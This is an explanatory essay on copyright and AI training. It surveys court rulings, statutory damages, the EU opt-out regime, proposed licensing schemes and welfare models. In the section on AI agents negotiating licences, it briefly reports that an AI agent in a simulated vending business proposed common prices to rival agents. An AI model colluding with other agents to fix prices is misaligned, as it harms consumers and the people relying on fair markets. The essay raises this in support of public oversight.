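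In the opinion, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. In a later case about generative AI, that difference could help either side. A chatbot that writes poems and computer code serves a purpose further from that of the books it was trained on, which favours the developer. But it can also put large numbers of substitutes on the market, which Ross's search engine could not do.

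The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but most of the large generative AI cases are in California and New York. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in those cases almost immediately. Interest groups are already divided over the decision. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that denies protection to words when there are very few ways to express an idea.

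Ross is close to the textbook case for a property rule. There was one owner, and the company Ross knew who it was, asked for permission and was refused. The company that moved a mobile home across the Jacques' land had also asked and been refused. If Ross had owed only a reasonable fee, Thomson Reuters would have had to supply a competitor that priced its service in line with Westlaw. Competition law may be better suited than copyright to the separate question of whether Thomson Reuters' power to refuse is good for lawyers and their clients.

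### Does a market for licences prove that permission is needed?

The three courts disagreed about lost licence fees. Suppose a developer would pay an author $500 for permission to train. If the law requires permission, free training costs the author $500. If it doesn't, the developer would have paid nothing, and the author has lost nothing. The $500 is therefore a loss only if the author has the entitlement, which is the question the court has to decide. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training licences for roughly this reason.

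The Third Circuit did take lost licensing opportunities into account. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing." The court added that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on the headnotes, and that the lack of licences to outsiders did not prove that no market existed. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had also found in 2025 that Ross threatened Westlaw's opportunities to license data.

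The reference to Thomson Reuters' own products partly avoids the circular reasoning, because the company's use of headnotes for training shows that they have value as training data, whatever the law requires of others. Deals between publishers and AI developers are weaker evidence, because a developer may sign one to avoid a lawsuit or to get convenient access to an archive. But each new deal makes it harder to argue that licensing is impossible.

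Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court stated its holding more narrowly. It relied on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose, and licensing was only one part of its analysis of market harm. A novelist suing the maker of a general chatbot could cite the passage on licensing but would still have to address the other fair use factors.

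| Case | What the developer copied | Ruling | Did lost training licences count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Bought and pirated books, for a generative model | Training fair; pirated library not fair | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Pirated books, for a generative model | Fair on the evidence in that case | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Westlaw headnotes, for a search engine | Not fair | Yes |

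In late October 2026, Mills reported that the cases testing generative AI directly were still before the courts. Canadian news publishers had added another on 19 October, accusing Anthropic of breaking their websites' terms and bypassing technical barriers. Such claims could succeed even if training itself is fair use, because they concern how the developer obtained the text.

### When will a court order a developer to stop?

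Winning on fair use does not guarantee a veto. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court rejected the practice of granting an injunction almost automatically once a right holder had proved infringement. A claimant has to show four things:

- it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired
- money would not be an adequate remedy
- the balance of hardship between the parties favours an injunction
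- an injunction would not harm the public interest

Courts have since applied the test to copyright. If a judge finds infringement but refuses the injunction, the developer can continue the infringing use and pay damages. The author then has the protection of a liability rule rather than a property rule.

Four justices added that money may be enough when the protected invention is only a small part of a product and its owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage. The earlier example of one book among a million in a finished model fits that description well. A judge could award the author something near the original $500 licence fee and leave the model running, instead of letting the author demand up to $5 million.

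In March 2025, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on music publishers' song lyrics while the case went on. The publishers had not shown irreparable harm, since money can compensate for lost licence fees.

Evidence that creators sell training licences helps to defeat fair use, at least in the Third Circuit, but it also suggests that they would accept money instead of an injunction. The Supreme Court has said that willingness to license does not automatically rule out an injunction, but owners who refused to license the user at all, as Thomson Reuters did, have the best claim to one. An injunction against Ross would have little to stop, because Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

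### How statutory damages add up

US statutory damages for copyright infringement range from $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. Copying one novel a hundred times still leads to one award. Someone who copied a few songs could bear these sums, but the statute applies the same range per work to a developer that copied a library.

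The class in *Bartz* covered 482,460 works, which gives the following totals.

| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Damages of up to $72.4 billion work as a property rule, even though no jury was likely to choose the highest figure for every book. A 3% chance of owing that much has an expected cost of about $2.2 billion, more than the settlement. The maximum was also more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025.

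Copyright owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Established publishers do this routinely, but many photographers, bloggers and foreign authors do not. An unregistered owner can still claim actual losses and the infringer's profits. But a blogger would find it very hard to show what one blog contributed to a chatbot's profits, and the lawsuit would cost far more than the likely award. A developer can therefore owe $150,000 for infringing a book that was registered in time, but practically nothing for the same infringement of a book that was not.

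### Can a court order a model destroyed?

The Copyright Act also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. This is simple to apply to downloaded files, but for a model, the court would first have to decide whether its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain a copy of the work. A model that can recite long passages of a novel holds the text in some form, but one that has learned only general patterns from novels may not. *The New York Times* asked in its 2023 lawsuit for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. A judge who followed *eBay* would probably hesitate to let a small part of the training data justify destroying a model that millions of people use.

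The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has gone further by obtaining orders that require companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 and paid a $1.5 million penalty over a diet app that had collected children's data without parental consent.

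Making a company delete what it built from the data removes its reason for taking the data. If Everalbum had only had to erase the photos, it could have kept the face recognition system it built from them. The order works like Calabresi and Melamed's "kicker", because it makes breaking the rule worse for the company than asking permission. However, the people in the photos still don't have the protection of a property rule, because they can't demand such an order themselves or sell the company a release from it.

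The precedent is also limited. The companies agreed to these orders, so no court tested how far the agency's power extends, and the models were small products that their makers could replace. Ordering the deletion of a leading language model over a fraction of its training data would be far harsher and would also harm its customers.

### What did the $1.5 billion in *Bartz* buy?

*Bartz* settled before a trial on damages. After Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of a class, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. According to Mills, the court gave final approval in July 2026.

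The payment came to about $3,109 per work before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, so an author could expect less than $1,555. The class covered far fewer works than Anthropic's seven million files, because many files were duplicates and the class included only works that had standard book identifiers and met registration deadlines. An author who had never registered a pirated book received nothing for it.

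In return, the class gave up its claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including any use in training up to August 2025. It kept its claims over the output of Anthropic's models and over later conduct. The settlement did not license future training, but if other judges follow Alsup, Anthropic can buy a copy of each book and train on it without a licence.

The settlement resembles a liability rule in that Anthropic took the books first and paid afterwards, and no author could undo the taking. But the parties negotiated the price, and the authors had much more leverage than a liability rule would have given them. Anthropic faced the threat of statutory damages, and an author who disliked the terms could leave the class and sue alone. Full damages under a liability rule would have been much lower if they covered only the sale each pirated copy replaced.

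This makes $3,109 a poor guide to the value of training rights. It is about four times the statutory minimum, and it reflects the legal risk of piracy more than a book's value to a model or the sales an author may lose to that model. Mills reports that claimants in other cases already cite the figure as a benchmark. A better comparison is HarperCollins's 2024 offer to some of its authors, which reportedly paid $5,000 per title for three years of training, split equally between author and publisher. A willing buyer and seller agreed on that price, although it covered only selected books and both sides knew of the pending lawsuits.

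The settlement strongly deters piracy of the listed books. Anthropic could have bought all of them for about $9.6 million at $20 each, so piracy was cheaper only if the chance of having to pay $1.5 billion was below about 0.6%. Buying a copy for every file, seven million in all, would have cost $140 million, which raises that threshold to about 9%. Either way, developers have a reason to obtain books lawfully, but they can do that without asking authors for permission.

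### Europe's right to object

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of material to find information such as patterns and trends. This permission does not apply if the right holder has expressly reserved the right, and for material online the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out of that.

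Under an opt-out system, authors fall under rule three and can neither refuse training nor demand payment unless they object properly. Objecting moves them to rule one, a property rule, which lets them refuse or name a price. This is easy for a newspaper with a technical department but may be too difficult for an individual author without technical help.

The EU's AI Act has strengthened the objection since August 2025 by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. According to the Act's preamble, the requirement applies to models sold in the EU even if they were trained elsewhere. Article 4 may not cover everything that happens in generative training, however. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the article did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised. A Hungarian court has also referred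 questions about Google's chatbot to the EU's highest court.

Judges have had trouble deciding what counts as a valid objection. In a case against LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets, a photographer relied on a picture agency's website terms, written in ordinary English, that forbade automated downloading. A Hamburg appeals court rejected this objection in December 2025 because the terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that a Dutch publisher had not properly reserved its rights because it blocked only a few named AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

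The usual tool for opting out is robots.txt, a small file that lists the crawlers a website's owner wants to keep out. Because the file applies to a web address rather than to a copyrighted work, a novelist can add it to a personal site but not to a library of pirated books, a fan's blog or a shop that displays sample chapters. The EU's intellectual property office found in 2025 that no single opt-out method had become standard, so careful copyright owners have to use several.

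Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has an interest in publicising the problem, and it sees only its own customers' sites. In December 2025, a New York judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, and ruled that ignoring it does not amount to breaking through a technical barrier.

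Many website owners still object. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had put about 5% of all its text off limits to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The big publishers that could most easily negotiate a licence are therefore also the ones opting out most. But a website's objection is weak evidence of what individual writers want, because the site's owner usually makes that choice for all of them.

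The opt-out also does not apply to past training. An author who objects in 2026 can keep a book out of later training runs, but cannot remove it from a model that a developer trained lawfully in 2024, and Article 4 does not require the developer to pay for that earlier use.

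## How could creators be paid without a right to refuse?

Under both American fair use and the EU's opt-out system, an author who cannot forbid training has no right to a fee. A liability rule would give authors a fee without a right to refuse, and scholars and governments have proposed several versions. The table compares these with two designs that keep the owner's right to refuse, and with training without payment.

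| Design | Who pays | Who sets the price | Who receives the money | What an objecting author can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust enrichment | Developer | A court | Professional creators who sue | Claim a fee, but not stop the training |
| Levy on AI services | Provider of the service | The legislature | Authors' organisations and cultural funds | Nothing |
| Statutory licence | Developer | The government | Copyright owners, through a central body | Nothing, under India's plan |
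| Learnright | Developer | The owner, by agreement | The owner | Refuse |
| Voluntary collective licence | Developer | The owners' organisation, by agreement | Its members | Stay out |
| Free training | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Withhold access to the work |

### Paying as if there had been a contract

The unjust enrichment proposal compares AI developers to patients treated in an emergency. If a man faints in the street and a passing doctor treats him, the man owes the doctor a normal fee, even though he did nothing wrong and never agreed to pay. An Arkansas court ruled this way in *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), after two doctors treated an unconscious man thrown from a streetcar. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that developers have likewise benefited from authors' work without stealing it or paying for it.

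A court sets the fee by imagining the bargain the two sides would have made if they had been able to negotiate. A doctor who saves a patient's life without a prior agreement, for example, can charge for the treatment but not for the value of the life. An author would similarly get a reasonable fee for the use of a book, not a share of everything the developer earns from the model. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan add that the fee must be low enough for training to continue, because the developer would not have agreed to a higher one.

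The assumption that a deal was always possible favours developers. In the earlier example, training on a book was worth $50 to the developer and cost the author $80 in sales, so they would not have made a deal in a real negotiation. A court that assumed otherwise would set a fee below $50 and leave the author more than $30 worse off.

People who benefit a stranger cannot always claim payment. A homeowner who installs security cameras makes the neighbours safer too, but they owe nothing, because the law treats going ahead without asking them to contribute as a waiver of payment. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that authors waived nothing, since many wrote before anyone foresaw generative AI, and some of their work was posted online by others. This argument is weaker for an essay that its author posts freely in 2026, knowing that developers will probably collect it.

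They would also treat amateurs differently. A passer-by with no medical training who saves a life cannot charge for it, and a court could similarly presume that hobby bloggers, unlike novelists and reporters, never expected payment. This would reduce the number of claims, although many writers fall in between.

The medical comparison is also meant to avoid the need to trace each work's effect on a model. The doctor earns the fee even if the patient dies, so an author would not have to prove that a particular book improved the model. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan go further and think it is enough that the work was available to the developer and that the developer had an interest in using it. The comparison fails here because the doctor can at least show that she treated the patient. If authors need not show that a developer used their books, almost every professional writer could sue every developer,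 and the court would still have to decide how much each writer should get.

American authors who claim unjust enrichment also face the obstacle of preemption. Unjust enrichment is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan try to avoid this by dividing AI development into stages. They accept that copyright covers copying works into a dataset and any copying in a model's output. But they argue that training itself copies nothing, so a claim for the unpaid labour behind the training data is a different kind of claim. They take some encouragement from *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). A website that transcribes song lyrics lost that case, but they think it lost only because of how it worded its complaint.

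Courts may not accept that division. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* asked whether fair use excused the copying done for training, which suggests they saw training as a copyright matter. As a fallback, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan suggest that judges could use the imagined bargain to guide remedies within copyright law. A judge can already refuse an injunction under *eBay*, but an owner who registered in time can normally insist on at least $750 per work in statutory damages, even if a reasonable fee would have been $20.

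### A levy on AI services

A levy would collect money from the whole industry without a lawsuit. *Win-Win* (Senftleben 2025) proposes that developers should be free to train on any work, even if its creator has opted out, and should pay once they put a product on the market. The provider of a generative AI system would owe a share of its revenue if the system's output could replace human literary or artistic work. Officials would decide this by asking whether the output would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. The provider of a chatbot that writes stories would therefore owe the levy, but the provider of a program that only looks for tumours in scans would not.

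Radio already works in a similar way. Under a 1996 treaty, performers and record producers have a right to fair payment when stations broadcast their recordings, rather than a right to forbid the broadcast. The payer also need not be the person who copies. Nobody can collect a fee from everyone who copies a song at home, so many European countries charge a levy to the companies that sell the recording equipment.

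Collecting societies, which manage rights on behalf of many authors, would receive the money. They could divide it by type of work, for example by giving illustrators more if users often ask for illustrations. They could also spend it on grants and cultural projects. In a 2013 case between Amazon and an Austrian collecting society, the EU's highest court accepted a law that sent half of the income from a copying levy to social and cultural institutions, provided that those institutions actually benefit the people entitled to the money and do not discriminate.

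A levy on revenue saves the cost of tracing works, but it doesn't compensate each author for a particular loss. For example, a 2% levy on $20 billion of revenue would raise $400 million, which could give four million authors $100 each, or give 20,000 of them grants of $20,000 and the rest nothing. Senftleben regards support for human creativity as a legitimate aim in itself, and also hopes that the levy will help human authors compete by making AI output more expensive. On that view, the levy is closer to a tax that funds the arts than to damages. It would also charge people who would never have hired a writer, such as someone who uses a chatbot to write a birthday poem.

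A share of revenue also gives the developer no reason to leave out a book whose use does $80 of harm for $50 of benefit, because the developer pays the same percentage whichever books it uses. An $80 fee for that book would lead the developer to leave it out.

Some scholars want developers to pay for the training itself. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia, for example, propose a statutory licence with fair remuneration for commercial training. Senftleben would delay payment until the product is on sale, so that a start-up or research project that never earns anything owes nothing.

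### India's proposal and the European Parliament's position

India has considered a full statutory licence, which its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed in a working paper on 8 December 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any work they had lawful access to and would owe royalties fixed under the statute. Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training* explains that lawful access includes bought books, subscription databases and public web pages, and that owners could not opt out. Pirated files would remain illegal, but an author's only reliable way to keep a book out of training would be to leave it unpublished.

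Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* reports that developers would owe royalties only once they launched a commercial product. The royalties would depend on revenue and apply retrospectively, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. A new central body would collect them, so a developer would deal with one organisation instead of millions of owners, and a poet whom no AI company would contact might still be paid.

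The objections come from both sides. Obhan, in *India AI copyright paper*, asks why private companies' access to training data should count as a matter of public interest. Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, worries that the royalty is really a tax on AI. PYMNTS notes that many artists object to AI training even with payment, and no royalty meets that objection.

Governments may also set the price badly or leave it unchanged for too long. In 1909, the US Congress let companies record any song whose owner had already allowed someone to record it, for a fee of two cents a copy, and the fee did not change until 1978. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the industry, though the percentage could be wrong from the start.

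The working paper did not change Indian law. In December 2025, a senior official said the government was working to amend its copyright law within three years, according to LexisNexis' *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025).

By contrast, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 that, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), asks the European Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier and to require full transparency about training data. If a developer did not meet the transparency duties, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. The Parliament also wants the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. These measures would strengthen the property rule by making it easier for authors to refuse.

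The resolution does not bind the Commission, which planned to review the 2019 copyright directive no earlier than June 2026. The Commission could still consider statutory licensing in that review. A study for the Parliament, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), had recommended a statutory licence with a modest royalty.

A legislature could also combine property and liability rules. Fagan (2026) would use a standard licence only where bargaining fails, so a large newspaper could negotiate its own deal while a blogger received the standard fee. But a low standard fee would give developers a reason to let the talks fail. In 2024, Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed pairing a levy with a simpler way for authors to opt out.

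### A new right to license training

The learnright proposed by Pasquale and colleagues would restore the property rule. Copyright owners would get a new exclusive right to license AI training, in addition to their existing rights, so authors would no longer depend on how a court applied fair use. Malone and Pasquale (2026) called for it again in July 2026 in *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright'*. A 2025 US Senate bill, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would similarly make AI firms liable for training on works without the owners' explicit consent.

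One objection to a learnright is the cost of negotiating with so many creators. Pasquale and colleagues answer that AI can learn from many sources, so the market should produce reasonable prices. But competition among those sources could also push prices close to zero. If a developer needs 1,000 novels and 10,000 similar ones are available, it can buy the cheapest. A learnright would be worth most to those with something unusual to sell, such as a news archive or a specialist database, and to authors who would rather refuse than be paid.

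### Owners who build their own licences

A property rule may lead to collective licensing without any statute. In *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996), Robert Merges argued that owners who repeatedly deal with the same kinds of user will set up organisations to license their rights together. ASCAP, an American songwriters' society, sells radio stations a blanket licence to play any song in its catalogue. Its members receive a share of the fees instead of bargaining over each broadcast. In effect, they have voluntarily exchanged a property rule for a liability rule, and people who know the trade work out the terms. Merges thought such organisations would usually set better prices than a legislature and could change them more easily.

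The history of photocopying supports part of this argument. Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, recalls that a court allowed government medical libraries to photocopy journal articles for researchers. A later court ruled against Texaco, whose scientists also copied articles, because the Copyright Clearance Center by then offered licences for this and the company could no longer rely on the claim that licensing was impossible. According to the Center's *Collective Management* (2026), such organisations pool rights, monitor uses and share out royalties under fixed rules. The Center sells these licences, so it has an interest in their success.

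Samuelson doubts that the same approach will work for training data. Much of the material on the internet has incomplete ownership records. Even for published books, old contracts may not settle who holds the training rights, which had already complicated Meta's search for licences. Outside music, the United States has few organisations able to collect and distribute the money, and these probably do not control enough rights. They also cannot supply the data itself, which is one reason developers prefer to deal with publishers.

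Such schemes also face legal and political problems. Owners who agree on a common price may need an exemption from competition law. A compulsory fee could protect the largest AI companies from new rivals that cannot afford it. Samuelson thinks Congress is unlikely to pass even a well-designed scheme. Earlier attempts failed. In the Google Books dispute, the court rejected a proposed settlement that would have paid $60 per book and given 63% of later revenue to a registry for copyright owners. When the US Copyright Office proposed a collective licence with a similar purpose, most responses were negative.

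Samuelson expects the cost of running a licence for training data to "swamp payouts". That is likely for ordinary web pages. If a fund paid out $500 million for a billion pages, each page would earn 50 cents, which would not cover the cost of finding its owner. It is less likely for registered books. In *Bartz*, the parties were able to list the works, and the payment for each was large enough to justify looking for the owners. Senftleben replies to Samuelson that a levy need not measure each work's contribution, because collecting societies can add the money to the sums they already distribute. That reduces the cost of paying authors, but it gives up on matching payments to use.

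Voluntary deals have become more common without a collective body. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing agreements between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. Most individual creators lack that kind of bargaining power, and some musicians complain that record labels are negotiating AI deals without consulting them.

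### Could AI agents make the deals?

Jurcys and Fenwick propose to lower transaction costs by letting software negotiate. A novelist might tell an AI agent, a program that can act on her behalf, to allow free use for research and charge ten cents for commercial use. A developer's agent would find hers, bargain with it and pay within a fraction of a second. She would keep her right to refuse, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

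In the earlier example, a bargaining cost of $50 prevented a deal that would have created $30 of value. If agents cut that cost to $1, the deal would go ahead and leave $29 to share. Bargaining this cheap would remove the main argument for a statutory licence.

Faster bargaining by agents would not remove every obstacle, because it does not reveal what the other side is willing to pay. Two agents can bluff just as two lawyers can. Jurcys and Fenwick describe an author's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. Both sides would have gained from a deal, but the agents never reach one. Agents could repeat this mistake across thousands of negotiations before anyone noticed.

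Agents may also learn to fix prices. In a simulated vending business that the company Andon Labs described in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. Jurcys and Fenwick therefore want public oversight, including records of negotiations and audits of pricing software.

The larger problem is that an agent can restrict access only to the copies it controls. A developer that can lawfully train on a second-hand novel need not negotiate with the author's agent. The agent also cannot settle whether the author or the publisher owns the training rights. Jurcys and Fenwick note that scholars once expected digital locks, and later blockchain, to make copyright licensing almost effortless. Agents are far better at negotiating than either technology, but developers will still need a legal or practical reason to seek permission.

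### The case for free training

Some scholars think developers should owe nothing. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) argued that nobody could license all the works in a large training set, because so many people own them and most photographs carry no ownership information. If the law required permission, they reasoned, either the training would not happen, so owners would not get paid, or only companies such as Google and Facebook, which had already collected large amounts of data for other purposes, could compete. They also expected gaps in the data to make AI less safe and less fair, for example by leaving a face recognition system with too few pictures of minorities.

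Lemley and Casey's other main argument is that copyright covers creative expression but not facts, so an owner should not be able to charge for the facts in a work. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, needs the fact that a photograph contains a stop sign, not the photographer's choice of lighting. Lemley and Casey accepted that this argument is weaker when a developer trains a system to write songs in the style of a particular singer. Most of their examples predate current chatbots and image generators, whose output often competes with the works they were trained on. The many licensing deals since 2021 also weaken the claim that getting permission is impractical, at least from large owners. But those deals do little to help a developer find a million photographers, and they would not rule out a levy, which requires no permission.

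Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*, start from the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage new work. They argue that human poets need no protection from AI that writes bad poetry, because people will go on paying the humans, and that society no longer needs copyright to get poems if AI writes good ones cheaply. They allow for an exception if AI could imitate every existing style but never invent a new one. Even then, they would protect only provably new works.

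The argument does not account for machine writing that is worse than human writing but cheap enough to take some of its sales. Suppose a novelist needs to earn $30,000 from a book, and AI fiction cuts her income from $36,000 to $24,000. She stops writing, although many readers still prefer her novels. She would continue if she received a training fee of $6,000 for each new book, but not if a levy paid her only $100.

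Goldstein and Salib expect contracts to fill such gaps, because AI companies that need new human writing can pay people to produce it, as they already do for specialised training data. These contracts work best when the developer can keep the material to itself. Once a novel is on sale, every developer can train on it for free, so each has a reason to let another company pay for the writing.

They reply to the complaint that training AI on creators' work without payment is unfair by arguing that the law often lets people profit from others' work. The Velvet Underground earned no royalties from the bands it influenced, and the parents of AI engineers have no claim on their children's employers. They would help people who lose income to AI through something like a universal basic income funded by general taxation, which would also cover customer service workers replaced by chatbots. That would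 spread the help more fairly than copyright does, but authors would have to wait for a legislature to create it.

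## What would each training-data rule do to creators, AI firms and consumers?

The novelist who gives up when her income falls below $30,000 is an invented example, and how many real creators resemble her is an empirical question. If people write and draw less when developers train on their work without payment, a fee can leave even the users of AI better off. Otherwise, a fee mainly moves money from one group to another. Several economists have modeled the rules and reached conflicting conclusions because they started from different assumptions.

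Most of the models measure total welfare, which is consumer surplus plus firms' profits and creators' net income, minus the cost of running the system. Consumer surplus is the most that people would have paid for something minus what they did pay. A royalty by itself moves money from AI firms to creators and leaves the total unchanged, but it can change the total by affecting prices and how much creators produce.

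### Paying for new works instead of old ones

Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, wrote the study that recommended a statutory licence to the European Parliament. He based it on his own model, which separates the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for existing works can't increase their number. By this reasoning, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid in *Bartz* led to no new books, unless it raised what authors expect to earn from their next one. Payments that increase the flow of new works are more useful, because AI trained only on old works gradually loses value.

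In the model, the value of AI to its users is

A = D × σ^γ × μ^m

D is the stock, and σ is coverage, the share of the stock that developers may train on. μ is the ratio of the flow of new works to the amount needed to replace outdated ones, capped at 1. Peukert set γ at 2.88, so keeping 10% of works out of training would cut the value of AI by about 26%. He set m at 0.5, so a 21% shortfall in new works would cut it by about 11%. Creators receive a percentage of AI firms' revenue as a royalty, which helps pay for new works.

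Peukert fitted the model mainly to US data. The data included a result from an experiment in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered people money to give up AI. From their answers, the two estimated that Americans gain about $97 billion a year from AI beyond what they pay for it. Peukert then compared four rules.

| Rule | Total welfare a year | Creators' net income from royalties |
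|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Licensing market | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free exception | $79.8 billion | None |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | None |

Peukert calls these figures "stylised illustrations" and warns that they are not policy advice.

The statutory licence produces the highest total, but creators would be unlikely to choose it because their net income falls from about $32.2 billion in the licensing market to almost nothing. Peukert intended this result. Royalties of about $2.2 billion just cover the cost of the extra works, and a higher royalty would raise prices without improving AI. Consumers gain more than creators lose, as their surplus rises from $54.9 billion in the licensing market to $96.7 billion under the licence. The royalty does not separately compensate creators for sales they lose to AI.

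The "modest" royalty that Peukert recommends takes roughly half of what users pay, with about $2.2 billion going to creators and about $2.3 billion staying with AI firms. In the model, competition between AI firms is almost perfect, so they charge a tiny fraction of what AI is worth to most users, and few users leave even if the price doubles.

The licensing market is even odder. AI firms keep $1.3 billion while creators net $32.2 billion, so royalties take more than 95% of sales. Creators in this market bargain on equal terms over a large part of what AI is worth to the public. Real deals are very different. The European Parliament study itself put their known value at $300 million or more by September 2025. If creators bargained less successfully, prices would fall and the licensing market would come closer to the statutory licence, as long as enough creators still took part. The $14.2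 billion gap between the two is therefore weak evidence against voluntary licensing.

The licence's advantage over free training depends on another assumption, that creators produce about 21% fewer works when developers use their work without paying. Total welfare in the model rises with the square of A, the value of AI, so an 11% loss in that value reduces welfare by 21%. Without the drop in output, total welfare under the free exception would be about $101 billion, slightly more than under the licence, because users would pay no royalty and nobody would have to administer one.

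The exception with an opt-out, which resembles the EU's present rule, ranks last even though Peukert assumes that only about 2% of right holders object. Each objection removes works from training, and creators who don't object still earn nothing. He took the 2% from a study of LAION, the image dataset in the Hamburg case. A few owners, such as stock photography sites, made most of the objections there, so the remaining images were no longer a representative sample.

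Administration costs could also change the ranking. Peukert assumed that they would take 10% of royalties, an average from 19 collecting societies, most of them in Western Europe. Higher costs, or a less competitive AI market, would push the best royalty towards zero. A regulator who is unsure of the right royalty should still set it slightly high, because losing some new works to a low rate does more harm than the small price rise caused by a rate slightly too high.

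### Do creators produce less when AI trains on their work?

The 21% figure comes from a study of Unsplash, a photography site that released some of its images for commercial AI research. Peukert and four co-authors compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures weren't. Uploads by the photographers in the release fell by about a fifth relative to uploads by the others, and new contributions became less novel and varied.

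The European Parliament study also cites three other results from image platforms. Lin (2024) found that output fell by 21% on a platform that used its contributors' material for training but stayed stable on a comparison platform. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that after a platform began to accept AI-generated images, the number of other images dropped by about 20%.

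The estimates are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. The photographers in Goldberg and Lam's study faced new competition, which would continue even if every developer paid for its training data. Lower-quality human creators suffered most, while customers gained from greater variety. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that some contributors moved to a site they liked better. If so, a 20% fall on one platform overstates the fall in the total number of new pictures.

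None of the four studies shows why people contributed less. Some may have expected to earn less, and others may have resented the use of their work. A fee would probably bring back the first group but not all of the second, though the studies did not test whether payment restores contributions. They also cover only stock images, and a novelist who spends three years on a book may react differently from a photographer who uploads pictures every week.

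Older evidence in the European Parliament study suggests that payment can increase creative work, up to a point. When Napoleon's rule brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. But when Britain and the United States later lengthened existing copyrights, prices rose and creators produced little or no extra work. Gaining a first reliable source of income seems to matter much more to creators' output than adding to an existing one.

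### When the two sides can bargain, and when they can't

Gans focuses on the timing of a creator's decision. In his model, a creator first invests in the quality of some content. An AI provider can then train more cheaply with that content, but some of its users will get the content or an imitation through the AI instead of buying the original.

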